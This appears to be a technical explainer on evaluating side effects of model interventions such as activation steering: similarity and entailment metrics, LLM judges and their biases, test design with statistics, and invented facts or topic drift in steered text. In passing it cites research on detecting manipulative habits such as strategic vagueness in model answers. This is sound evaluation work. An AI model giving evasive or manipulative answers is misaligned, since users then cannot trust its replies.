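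A good classifier should also catch reversals, but it is unclear how often classifiers do so in practice. Frias tried one as a replacement for the failed similarity check. The chance that it ranked a faithful rewrite above a distorted one was 0.83 on the texts used during development and 0.53 on texts written separately. The separate set had only 40 pairs, so the uncertainty range for the second figure is 0.36 to 0.71, and the classifier could be anything from worse than chance to fairly helpful.

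Automatic scores can also raise false alarms by changing when the meaning hasn't. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested whether six consistency scores stayed the same when GPT-4o rewrote summaries in seven ways meant to preserve their meaning. The two scores based on entailment shifted moderately, mainly when the rewrite was shorter or expressed the same claim through a negation ("not guilty" for "innocent" would be an example). MiniCheck, the steadiest of the six, also had trouble with equivalent negations, especially in legal texts. No human checked that every rewrite was equivalent to the original, so some of the shifts may reflect real changes in meaning.

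Long answers have to be split up, because many of these classifiers accept only short passages. Mujahid and colleagues compared each sentence of a summary with the most similar passages of the source, kept the best score for each sentence, and averaged those scores. Averaging dilutes the effect of a single bad sentence, which is also a weakness of perplexity. If 19 sentences score 1 and one dangerous sentence scores 0, the average is 0.95. Reporting the lowest sentence score as well would reveal the problem, but it would also cause more false alarms.

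### Questions, claims, numbers and names

A question-answering check generates questions from one text, looks for the answers in both, and compares them. For example, software might generate "What kind of drug is amoxicillin?" from the baseline. The answer is "a penicillin" in the baseline, "an antibiotic" in the answer with the bad reason, and missing from the evasive one. The check misses any change that the questions don't cover. If the questions come only from the altered answer, for instance, they won't cover a fact it has dropped. The software also has to decide whether two short answers match, which raises the same difficulties with paraphrases on a smaller scale.

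Comparing answers one claim at a time keeps a single error from being overlooked among many correct statements. A language model splits the baseline answer into claims such as "Amoxicillin is a penicillin", and an entailment test or an LLM judge marks each one as supported, contradicted or missing in the altered answer. The altered answer should then be split and checked against the baseline in the same way, to find claims that the intervention added.

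Even people find the categories hard to apply. When annotators checked the reconstructed news articles, their agreement was moderate (0.40 to 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They disagreed mostly about whether a fact was distorted or missing, and less about whether it had been preserved. Splitting an answer into claims can also lose the connection between them. The answer with the bad reason becomes "Amoxicillin is an antibiotic" and "Amoxicillin can trigger the same reaction", which are both true. Neither claim includes the word "so", which carried the faulty logic, and the only remaining sign of the problem is the missing statement that amoxicillin is a penicillin.

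Matching numbers and names is cruder, but it takes little computation and is easy to inspect. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) extracted numerals with one rule and capitalised terms with another, which skipped ordinary words at the start of a sentence. The score is the share of the original's items that reappear in the rewrite. Matching is exact, so 0.37 rewritten as 37% counts as lost. The score also misses cases where the rewrite attaches a correct number to the wrong quantity, because the number itself still matches. A text with no numerals or capitalised terms automatically gets a perfect score.

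### Which method should catch which change

The table applies each method to the four altered answers about amoxicillin. Entries marked "calculated" follow from the rules above, and entries marked "measured" are based on tests of similar changes in other texts. The rest are expectations.

| Method | Topic (Fleming) | Evasive answer | Bad reason | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (recall) | Yes: 0.17 (calculated) | Yes: 0.08 (calculated) | No: 0.83 (calculated) | No: 0.83 (calculated) |
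| Embedding similarity | Probably: the subject is different, though both texts mention penicillin | Partly: the subject is still drug allergies | No: almost all the wording is the same | Unreliable: Adeola and Frias found high similarity after small factual edits (measured) |
| BERTScore | Probably: few tokens have a close match | Partly: related words still match | No: "antibiotic" is close to "penicillin" | Unreliable: Zhang and colleagues found high ranks for factual errors (measured) |
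| Entailment in both directions | Yes: neutral both ways | Yes: neutral both ways | Probably, but only with the altered answer as premise | It should find a contradiction, but Frias's classifier was near chance on new texts (measured) |
| Questions from the baseline | Yes: the text has no answers to them | Yes: the text has no answers to them | Only if a question asks about the type of drug | Yes: the answers conflict |
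| Single claims | Yes: the baseline's claims are missing | Yes: the baseline's claims are missing | Yes: one claim is missing | Yes: the claims conflict |
| Numbers and names | No: 1.00 (calculated) | No: 1.00 (calculated) | No: 1.00 (calculated) | No: 1.00 (calculated) |

The last row looks absurd because the baseline contains no numerals and capitalises words only at the start of sentences, so it has no numeral or name for the other answer to omit. Running the rules in reverse would flag the answer about Fleming, since neither "1928" nor "London" occurs in the baseline, but it would still miss the other three changes.

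Claim splitting looks best in the table, but partly because every entry in its row is an expected result rather than a measured one. It relies on an entailment test or a judge to mark each claim, so their mistakes will carry over into its results. Word overlap catches the evasive answer, but this doesn't show that it detects changes in meaning, since it would score a good paraphrase almost as low.

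### Two cases in which the measures disagree

*Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (Inoshita, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite 800 news items to make them less upsetting. The BALANCED mode replaced sensational words with neutral ones, and the COOL mode also added a sentence of background. Inoshita then compared each rewrite with its original in two ways.

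| Measure | BALANCED | COOL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean embedding similarity | 0.846 | 0.827 |
| Original implies rewrite | 95.1% | 27.8% |
| Neutral | 3.0% | 68.6% |
| Original contradicts rewrite | 1.9% | 3.6% |

The two modes seem about equally faithful when judged by embedding scores, but their entailment rates differ by 67 percentage points. Inoshita attributes this gap to the classifier treating the background sentence in COOL as additional information. This is plausible because the premise was the original news item, which can't imply background that it doesn't contain.

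This does not show that the entailment test gave a false alarm. "Neutral" means that the original does not settle whether the rewrite is true. GPT-4.1-mini supplied the background, and neither measure checked whether it was correct. The test also checked only whether the original implied the rewrite, so a rewrite that dropped half of the original could still have counted as implied. It found an apparent contradiction in 3.6% of the 800 news items, or about 29, roughly twice as many as in the other mode, and the average similarity does not reveal them.

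The disagreement in Nakajima and Mizuno's study concerns lost details. They had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts by condensing each into bullet points and then expanding these into a new abstract, which gave 91,953 usable rewrites. The mean embedding similarity to the original ranged from 0.899 to 0.946 across versions, compared with an average of 0.109 for pairs of unrelated abstracts. Yet on average the rewrites kept only 75% to 90% of the numerals and 70% to 87% of the capitalised terms.

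The average scores understate the loss of numerals in one respect, because about a third of the original abstracts contained none and so scored 100% automatically. Removing these abstracts lowers the average for Llama 4 Maverick, the version with the lowest score, from 75% to about 63%. However, some numerals counted as lost had only changed format, and an abstract can often do without a figure. For every version, at least half of the rewrites kept all the numerals, so the losses were concentrated in a minority.

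Two people also read 80 of the rewrites and noted recurring changes. One rewrite dropped the word "weakly" from a reported increase, and another described a titration procedure that the original did not mention. Matching numerals would not detect the missing "weakly", and its absence would probably barely change a similarity score for the whole abstract. The readers were looking for patterns, so their notes don't show how common such changes are.

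### Agreement with the baseline is not correctness

All of these methods measure agreement with the baseline, which is also a language model's output and can be wrong. If the baseline had given the false answer about amoxicillin and the intervention had corrected it, embedding similarity would give the same score as before, because it is symmetric, and an entailment test would again report a contradiction. Neither result shows which answer is right. An intervention that preserves all of the baseline's answers, mistakes included, gets a perfect score. To establish that a change made an answer worse, an evaluator needs to compare both answers with a trusted source, such as a drug reference or an answer key.

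Agreement with the baseline can also be too high. If a developer edits a model to name a new Prime Minister, an answer identical to the baseline means the edit has failed. Researchers who rewrite texts in a new style have long had this problem. In *Style Transfer Through Back-Translation* (2018), human raters judged whether the sentiment was the same in context, because the literal meaning is likely to change along with the style. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, note that the usual similarity scores were not designed to separate differences in style from differences in content. They found that such scores can still correlate well with human judgments on existing test sets, which gives a misleading picture of the scores' suitability.

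An evaluator can deal with part of this by choosing prompts carefully. If the intervention should not affect the answer to a prompt, any loss of content is suspicious. When the answer is supposed to change, a single similarity score mixes the intended change with any damage. Comparing the answers claim by claim is more useful for these prompts because the evaluator can list in advance which claims should change and leave them out of the score.

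## Model judges, human raters and the design of a before-and-after test

An LLM judge can read the user's question and a list of the changes the developer intended along with both answers, whereas similarity scores and entailment tests normally use only the answers. But a judge makes mistakes, so evaluators have to check its verdicts against human ratings. They also need to know how much the baseline model's answers vary without any intervention, since a chatbot rarely words an answer the same way twice.

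### Setting up a judge

A judge's instructions contain a rubric, which defines what to rate and what each score means. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built their rubrics from one template. It has a one-sentence definition of the behaviour, the user's request, the model's response, and usually four rating levels, each with a short description and a worked example. The judge must reply with a single number. Instead of recording that number, the researchers took the probability *p(r)* that the judge gave to each rating *r* and calculated the average:

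$$s=\sum_{r=1}^{4} r\,p(r)$$

Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.9 to a rating of 2 and 0.1 to a rating of 3. The probability-weighted average score is 2.1. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 after the intervention, the score rises to 2.4, although the most likely rating is still 2. Calculating this score requires access to the judge's token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't offer. The alternative is to ask the judge several times and take the average or majority rating.

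Ong and colleagues had each response rated on its own, while Adarsh and colleagues showed the judge the steered and unsteered answers together. The judge had to quote relevant words from each, explain any difference in two or three sentences, and then score both texts from 0 to 2. Paired rating should make small differences easier to find, but the order of the answers can affect the result, so evaluators often run every pair in both orders. Many judges only have to pick the better answer, which is a poor way to look for side effects because two answers can be equally good and still assert different things.

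Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments removes some errors, but not those the judge makes every time. If a judge is wrong 20% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three votes is wrong about 10% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, was almost perfectly consistent when it saw the same pair again (0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect), yet it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Every pair was shown in both orders, so a judge with no position bias would have chosen each position 50% of the time.

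Broad categories are easier for a model judge than fine ones. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a judge to sort how models respond when a user disputes a claim into four categories. Where two people had agreed on the category, the judge matched them 44.9% of the time, and 85.2% of the time when the categories were merged into "kept the claim" and "dropped it". A rubric for side effects could therefore ask four yes-or-no questions (whether the topic, the response to the question, the reasons and the facts each stayed the same) and require a quotation for every difference.

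### How closely judges agree with people

Raw agreement flatters a judge when one verdict is much more common than the others. If 5% of answers have changed, a judge that always reports "no change" is right 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the judge and a person agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. For the judge that never reports a change, both are 0.95, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. A review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), cites a dataset on which raw agreement was 0.80 but kappa was only 0.59.

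Norman and colleagues equate 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench, a common test of model judges, with a kappa of about 0.48. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but that correction alone doesn't explain the whole drop, because a chance agreement of 50% would still give a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure also excludes pairs that people called a tie, and this may explain the rest.

Macocco and colleagues compared their judge's scores with their own blind ratings of about 1,200 texts. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a two-point disagreement more than a one-point disagreement. Kappa was 0.779 for whether the target concept was present, 0.620 for fluency and 0.456 for following the instruction. The judge and the raters gave identical scores about equally often for concept presence (84%) and fluency (85%), but kappa was lower for fluency because the fluency scores were more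 closely clustered, which makes chance agreement more likely.

The low figure for following instructions is the most worrying for detecting evasive answers. In 176 cases the judge gave full marks and the human rater gave only 1 out of 2. Typically, the prompt was something like "Explain a belief" and the model described what beliefs are in general. A judge that accepts this may also accept a reply about drug allergies that never says whether the patient can take amoxicillin.

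Adarsh and colleagues started with 26 features of discourse and kept 15 after comparing the judge with one person on 120 pairs. For the 12 common features they kept, the mean kappa was 0.48 for agreement on whether a feature had increased, decreased or stayed the same. Agreement on the scores was often lower. For how much a text refers to its own author or system, it was 0.14, compared with 0.55 for the direction of change. The features they dropped include hedging and neutrality, which would have helped to find evasive answers.

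They kept the other three features (ambiguity, contradiction and metaphor) because these had a mean score of 0.90 on a different measure, meant for rare labels. These features were absent from both texts in more than 85% of pairs, so a judge that never reported them would have agreed with the person most of the time. The 0.90 is therefore weak evidence that the judge finds a contradiction when there is one.

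A kappa near 0.5 can support a claim about an average over many pairs, if the judge makes the same kinds of error before and after the intervention, but it is too low to support a verdict on a single answer. The low agreement may not be due to the judge. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had labelled texts. In the seven with clearer concepts, average agreement among people was 0.61, and agreement between people and nearly all the models was between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, agreement among people was only 0.28, and the same models' agreement with people was between 0.29 and 0.44. Since Adarsh and colleagues used only one human rater, their figures can't show whether the judge was poor or the features were hard to rate.

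Using a second model judge is cheaper than hiring people, but agreement between judges is much weaker evidence than agreement with human raters. Ong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between judges from two model families. When one of the researchers rated 20 responses for each of 15 behaviours, the correlation between judge and researcher ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 and passed their threshold of 0.70 for only four of the 15. The researcher's ratings were not fully independent, because a language model drafted them and the researcher corrected them. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, shows a smaller gap, with an average correlation of 0.83 among its judges and about 0.65 between judges and individual people.

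A judge's agreement with people on ordinary text may not carry over to altered text either. In the healthcare review, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people at a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts, but at 0.24 when the concepts had been tampered with. The sample used to validate a judge should therefore include answers from the altered model.

### Length, order and tone

Early studies found that model judges tended to favour long answers and answers in a particular position. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated such tests on two older judges and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They measured an excess, the share of verdicts that flip after an irrelevant change minus the share that flip when the judge gets the same prompt again.

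Swapping the two answers produced an excess of at most 6 points for the 2026 judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the older ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five 2026 judges were biased against a better answer once it had been padded. An emotional tone or an invented citation could still bias them against the better answer. Some of these reactions may be reasonable, since the rewrites may have made the answers less clear and some citations were implausible.

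Other studies found less consistent effects of length. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges (below 0.011), but they used only one rubric. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three judges favoured expanded answers, Claude favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was roughly neutral. If an intervention makes answers longer, one judge could therefore rate them as better and another as worse. Adarsh and colleagues found that some absolute scores also correlated with word count, at up to about 0.6, although an answer with more reasoning will naturally be longer.

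An evaluator can test for this by padding some baseline answers without changing their content and asking the judge to compare them with the originals. Any change in substance that the judge reports is a false alarm. The evaluator can do the same with politer or more formal rewrites if the intervention is likely to produce them.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested a cheaper kind of judge, which returns a probability for each allowed verdict without writing text. Such judges cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, so an evaluator could afford many more comparisons. But all eight were sensitive to order and tone. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced a typical judge's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

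### Fluent answers that are false

A judge can accept a wrong answer because the reasoning given with it is convincing. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, gave judges short factual answers, with and without the reasoning that the answering model had written. In one set, where only 23.2% of the answers were right, the small judge Qwen3-8B accepted about half of the wrong answers when it saw them alone and about 86% when it also saw the reasoning. It accepted fewer answers when four true but irrelevant sentences were inserted at the start of the reasoning, which suggests that it had accepted some answers partly because the reasoning read smoothly.

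With the reasoning shown, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger judge, accepted 8% of the wrong answers, down from 29% without it. But it also rejected 44% of the right answers, up from 9%. Showing a judge more text can therefore raise or lower its error rates.

Missing information is harder to detect than false information. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in one of two answers and asked seven judges to choose the better answer. On a difficult set, the most accurate judge overall, again Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose correctly in 81% of pairs with a false fact but only 37% of pairs where one answer omitted an important qualification. Guessing would give 50%. With only 30 omission pairs, the low score could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the judge noticed the omissions. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

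A relevance score cannot replace a fact check. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.08 between an answer's relevance and its correctness. Giving the judge a trusted answer helps, but the judge can still miss a difference between that answer and the model's. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of how well models remember users, classified 96 errors made by the judge DeepSeek-R1. In 21 of them, the judge had marked a wrong answer as correct.

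Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, compared judging whole answers with checking them claim by claim. They took correct answers and wrote four increasingly false but equally fluent versions of each. In one example, the date of American independence moves from July to August 1776, and by the last version the colonies have gained independence from Spain. A method that split the answers into claims and compared these with the correct answer tracked the increase in errors better than judges that rated the whole answer.

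Judges also do better when they know what to look for. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested whether judges could find manipulative habits in a model's answers, including strategic vagueness. Methods that seemed strong in controlled tests failed under more open conditions, and using larger models or reasoning models did not close the gap. Part of the difficulty is that when few answers have changed, false alarms can outnumber real changes. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 answers have changed, and a judge catches 90% of changes but also flags 5% of unchanged answers. It will flag about 9 real changes and 50 false ones. These flags are still useful if someone reads all 59 answers, but the raw count would overstate the number of changes almost sixfold.

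### Building the test

Suppose a developer has steered a model to be more polite and wants to know what else has changed. Before seeing any output, the evaluator should write down that the tone may change but the facts, reasons and verdicts should not. The evaluator should also decide in advance the smallest effect that would matter. Lukassen and colleagues reported a bias only when they were confident that it affected more than 5 prompts in 100.

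The prompts should include some close to the target, such as complaints and requests for criticism, and some far from it, such as questions about medicines, arithmetic and history. Ong and colleagues used 16 prompts from each of six groups, including vague requests ("Book me a flight."), coding problems and borderline harmful questions. Evaluators can also search for failing prompts adaptively, but they can't use prompts found that way to estimate how common the failures are.

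Next, the evaluator runs the baseline model twice on every prompt and the altered model once, all with the settings that users will have. The judge compares the two baseline answers with each other, and then the first baseline answer with the altered one, without knowing which comparison is which. If *d* is the share of pairs that differ in substance, *B* and *B′* are the baseline samples and *A* is the altered one, the excess is

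$$E=d(B,A)-d(B,B')$$

Lukassen and colleagues used the same subtraction for judges. If the evaluator turned off random sampling, the two baseline answers would normally be identical, so every difference would seem to come from the intervention, even on questions where users already get varying answers.

A random intervention of the same size serves as a control. For steering, the control is a random direction of equal length. For filtered training data, it is another model trained after removing an equal number of random documents, which is expensive. If the random version causes the same excess, the altered answers are still a problem for users, but the politeness direction is not the specific cause. Ong and colleagues found that random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, but they checked only six cases with a single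 random seed.

Varying the intervention's strength provides another check, because a real effect should usually grow with strength. Ong and colleagues sampled four answers to each prompt at each of five strengths. They limited the range so that perplexity rose by no more than 20%, then fitted a straight line to each prompt's scores and averaged the slopes. A straight line can miss an effect that appears only at high strength or reverses direction. In their data, between 12% and 23% of the fits departed significantly from a line, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

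Testing many behaviours will produce some positive results by luck. On one model, Ong and colleagues tested 3,432 combinations of steered and measured behaviour. With the usual 5% threshold, about 172 would look significant even if steering had no side effects at all. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results called significant. The evaluator sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

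$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\times 0.05$$

The *k* smallest then count as significant. For example, suppose the four smallest p-values from 20 tests are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for the first four are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so only the first two results count as significant.

Finally, at least two people should read a sample of the pairs without knowing which answer came from which model. The sample should include pairs that the judge passed as well as pairs that it flagged, because any changes the judge missed are among the pairs it passed. Suppose the judge flags 45 of 500 pairs, and readers find 3 changes in a random 100 of the 455 it passed. The judge has then probably missed about 14 changes in all.

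### How many prompts are enough

In this invented example, the two baseline answers differ in substance on 5% of 500 prompts, and the baseline and altered answers differ on 9%. The excess is 4 points. Treating the two sets of comparisons as independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{500}+\frac{0.09\times0.91}{500}}\approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction.

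| Prompts | Excess | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 points | 3.6 points | −3 to 11 points |
| 500 | 4 points | 1.6 points | 0.8 to 7.2 points |
| 1,250 | 4 points | 1.0 point | 2.0 to 6.0 points |

With 100 prompts, the excess is indistinguishable from noise. That doesn't show that the intervention is harmless, because the interval also includes an excess of 11 points. With 500 prompts, there is good evidence of some side effect. A developer who cares only about effects above 2 points would need about 1,250 prompts to show that the effect is that large.

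The comparisons aren't really independent, since they use the same prompts and share a baseline answer. This usually helps. Of the 500 prompts, 25 differ between the baseline samples and 45 differ after the intervention. If 15 prompts are in both groups, 30 changed only with the intervention and 10 only between the baseline samples. The standard error then depends on those 40 prompts:

$$\frac{\sqrt{30+10-(30-10)^2/500}}{500}\approx 0.0125$$

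This is about 1.3 points instead of 1.6. But 500 prompts made by rewording 50 questions contain much less information than 500 separate questions, so the formula would make the result look too certain.

The judge's errors also distort the measured rate of changes. If the judge catches a share *s* of real changes and flags a share *f* of unchanged pairs, a true rate π appears as *f* + (*s* − *f*)π. When *s* and *f* are the same in both comparisons, subtracting one rate from the other cancels the false alarms and leaves the real excess multiplied by *s* − *f*. With *s* at 80% and *f* at 2%, a measured excess of 4 percentage points corresponds to a real one of about 5.1.

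The cancellation fails if the intervention changes the style of the answers in a way that changes the judge's error rate. Suppose politer answers raise the false-alarm rate from 2% to 6%. The measured excess would be about 3.8 points even if the steering had changed no facts, reasons or verdicts. More prompts would only make this wrong result look more certain, so the test with polite rewrites of baseline answers is worth doing first.

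Detecting rare changes requires far larger samples. If a particular error appears in none of 500 altered answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 6,000 per million.

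## Topic drift, invented content and changed style in steered text

Steering acts on every token a model writes, so it can change far more of an answer than the behaviour it targets. These side effects depend partly on the examples used to find the steering direction.

### How contrasting examples become a direction

The usual steering vector is the average difference between a model's activations on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that don't. With *n* pairs of texts, the vector at a given layer is

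$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right)$$

Here *h*ᵢ⁺ and *h*ᵢ⁻ are the activations on the two texts of pair *i*. Activation Addition uses a single pair and adds the vector at one token position (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). Contrastive Activation Addition, the method used for most of the results below, averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every token.

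Subtraction leaves every difference between the two texts, including those the developer did not intend. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) keeps accidental differences small by using short sentences that differ in one word, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". But few safety behaviours can be isolated by changing one word. An honest answer and a dishonest one will normally also differ in length, vocabulary and claims.

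Suppose 80% of a developer's honest examples happen to be formal, but only 30% of the dishonest ones. Suppose also that honesty adds a fixed vector *b* to the activations and formality adds another, *f*. (Real activations are only roughly like this.) The average difference is then

$$v = b + (0.8-0.3)f = b + 0.5f$$

At a steering strength of 2, the developer adds 2*b* + *f* to every token. More examples with the same imbalance won't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the wrong mixture. The same thing happens in image generation, where *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) warns that a direction for age computed mostly from old men also encodes gender.

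In an extreme case, a steering vector captures little except an accidental difference between the examples used to build it. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model pairs of statements and asked whether the first implied or contradicted the second. The model always answered "entailment". It was right that "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice", but it also accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, she is married to herself. To correct this, Yuan and Vlachos built a vector from the difference between activations on items the model got right and items it got wrong. Almost all the items it got right had one label and almost all the items it got wrong had the other, so the vector mostly captured a preference for one label over the other.

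Applying the vector only to questions whose correct answer was "contradiction" raised accuracy to 100%, which looked like a complete repair. Applying it to questions that the model already answered correctly 99.6% of the time lowered accuracy to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" where there was none. Raising the probability of the label directly had much the same effect as steering. A check on unrelated tasks could easily have missed the problem, since trivia questions, for example, don't use that label. The problem showed up on questions that were similar to the target questions and that the model could already answer.

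### Invented facts in steered summaries

Summaries are a good place to look for invented content because they can be checked against the source text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while they summarised one dataset each of chat conversations, news stories and scientific papers. The largest models were well above the usual size for this research. The researchers built steering directions for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, mostly from 100 pairs of contrasting texts each, and tried strengths from −5 to 5.

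Steering moved topic, sentiment and readability in the intended direction. Toxicity hardly rose until the steering was strong enough to badly degrade the text, probably because the models' safety training counteracted it. At steering strengths beyond 2 in either direction, summary quality dropped sharply for every model, though less for larger ones.

Braun and colleagues describe two stages of damage as steering strength increases. The model first makes up facts that suit the attribute it is being steered towards, then starts repeating words associated with that attribute.

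In one of their examples, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model summarised a news story about the airline Finnair after the loss of flight MH17 over Ukraine. Without steering, the model wrote that Finnair had to backtrack on its claim that it didn't fly over Ukraine, after criticism on social media. When steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, it wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". It called the absence of flights over Ukraine a great relief, but later said the airline had continued to fly there. It also said Finnair had sent its sympathy to Singapore Airlines, although MH17 was a Malaysia Airlines flight. That last error has nothing to do with positive sentiment, so not every error in steered text reflects the attribute being steered.

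To see how common such errors were, the researchers counted contradictions of the source by hand in 25 news summaries per setting.

| Model and steered property | Strength −1.5 | Unsteered | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, sentiment | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 1B, readability | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 8B, sentiment | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Any one of these rises could be chance, but the combined sentiment results are more convincing, with 26 contradictions in 100 steered summaries compared with 5 in 50 unsteered ones. Braun and colleagues also conclude that steering for sentiment causes more invention than steering for readability. This is plausible because making a summary of bad news cheerful requires changing its content, while simplifying it only requires different words. The evidence for this is weaker, resting mainly on 19 contradictions against 12 in the smaller model. The unsteered counts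 are also needed because someone who read only the steered summaries would blame steering for errors that the 1-billion-parameter model also makes without it.

Invented facts are harder to notice than repetition. A summary that repeats one phrase ten times is obviously broken, and a simple count of distinct words will flag it. Invented praise is written in good English and raises the sentiment score, so the false statement makes the intervention look more successful by the developer's measure. A reader who asked for an upbeat summary has no reason to suspect one, and will find the error only by going back to the article.

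The order of the two stages is less certain than their existence. Braun and colleagues based the order on reading examples. They also had GPT-5 mini rate 250 summaries at each steering strength for faithfulness and fluency, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Strength | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

In this run, fluency fell at least as early as faithfulness, and much further. The text became simpler as steering strength rose, so the steered property was evidently readability, for which the researchers expected few inventions. A similar curve for sentiment would show whether false facts appear before fluency falls. On current evidence, a fluency check might give some warning with one property and none with another.

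Most of the other measured properties did not shift. Steering for topic left sentiment and readability about the same, and steering for sentiment left topic, readability and toxicity about the same, until the text broke down. However, steering towards toxicity also made summaries more negative, which is unsurprising because toxic examples are mostly negative, though negative examples need not be toxic.

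This suggests that not every direction is strongly mixed up with every other, but the result covers only four broad properties, and none of the four scores measures factual accuracy. A summary can stay on topic and have a normal readability score but still include an invented event.

The researchers tried two ways to limit the damage. The first skipped steering at any token where the activation had already moved past the average of the positive examples, which reduced the loss of quality but weakened the intended effect. The second combined weaker steering with an instruction in the prompt, which gave the best balance between control and quality at moderate strengths. An instruction alone barely affected quality, and for larger models it gave about as much control as steering.

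### Losing the topic while staying fluent

An open-ended request gives the model no source text to keep it on topic. Yang and colleagues tested models on such requests with SteerScope, their suite of fifteen measures. One measures whether the target concept appears, eleven cover side effects, and three cover how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training examples. They compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tested 500 concepts and counted a method as successful if the model worked the concept into its answers to ordinary requests.

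GPT-4o mini rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the request, and fluency. The table shows changes from the unsteered 2-billion-parameter model on English prompts for 50 of the concepts.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
| Prompting, with an instruction written for each concept | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
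| Prompting, with one fixed instruction | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 |
| Difference of averages | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

A-PSR is a form of activation steering that learns a direction for every layer and adjusts the steering strength at each token. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small add-on weights. The last row is the plain average difference described above.

A-PSR lowered the model's relevance score by 24% of the scale but its fluency score by only 3% of the scale. For LoRA, the drops were 15% and 1%. An evaluator who checked only fluency would have judged the first four methods nearly harmless. By contrast, the plain average difference damaged relevance and fluency about equally, so a fluency check would have detected the problem. It also did the least to introduce the concept.

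The gap was smaller on the 9-billion-parameter model. A-PSR lost 0.198 points of relevance and 0.104 of fluency there, and prompting with a tailored instruction lost about 0.04 of each.

The task itself causes some loss of relevance. For example, advice on houseplants that also mentions maritime law will be less relevant than advice that doesn't. The instructions made this worse by telling the model to mention the concept even if it seemed out of context. The fixed instruction went further and required related content even if it made no sense. On the larger model, that instruction reduced relevance by 0.514 points, while fluency rose slightly. Because the model was following its instruction, this loss was not a side effect.

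It is fairer to compare methods that had the same goal. A-PSR learned from the same tailored instructions that the prompting baseline used, and on the smaller model it lost more than four times as much relevance as the baseline. A-PSR also scored higher on expressing the concept, which may explain part of the difference.

The training examples may also have encouraged drift. A language model wrote the positive examples, and it had to include the concept even if the result was not fully coherent. It also wrote the negative examples, for which it had to respond naturally and avoid the concept. A vector built from these pairs could therefore carry some incoherence along with the concept, much as the honesty vector above carried formality.

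The relevance score is also narrow, because the judge was told to consider only whether the answer was on the same topic as the request, regardless of how informative it was. An answer that stayed on houseplants but gave no advice should still get 2 out of 2, so these figures don't measure whether answers were evasive or false.

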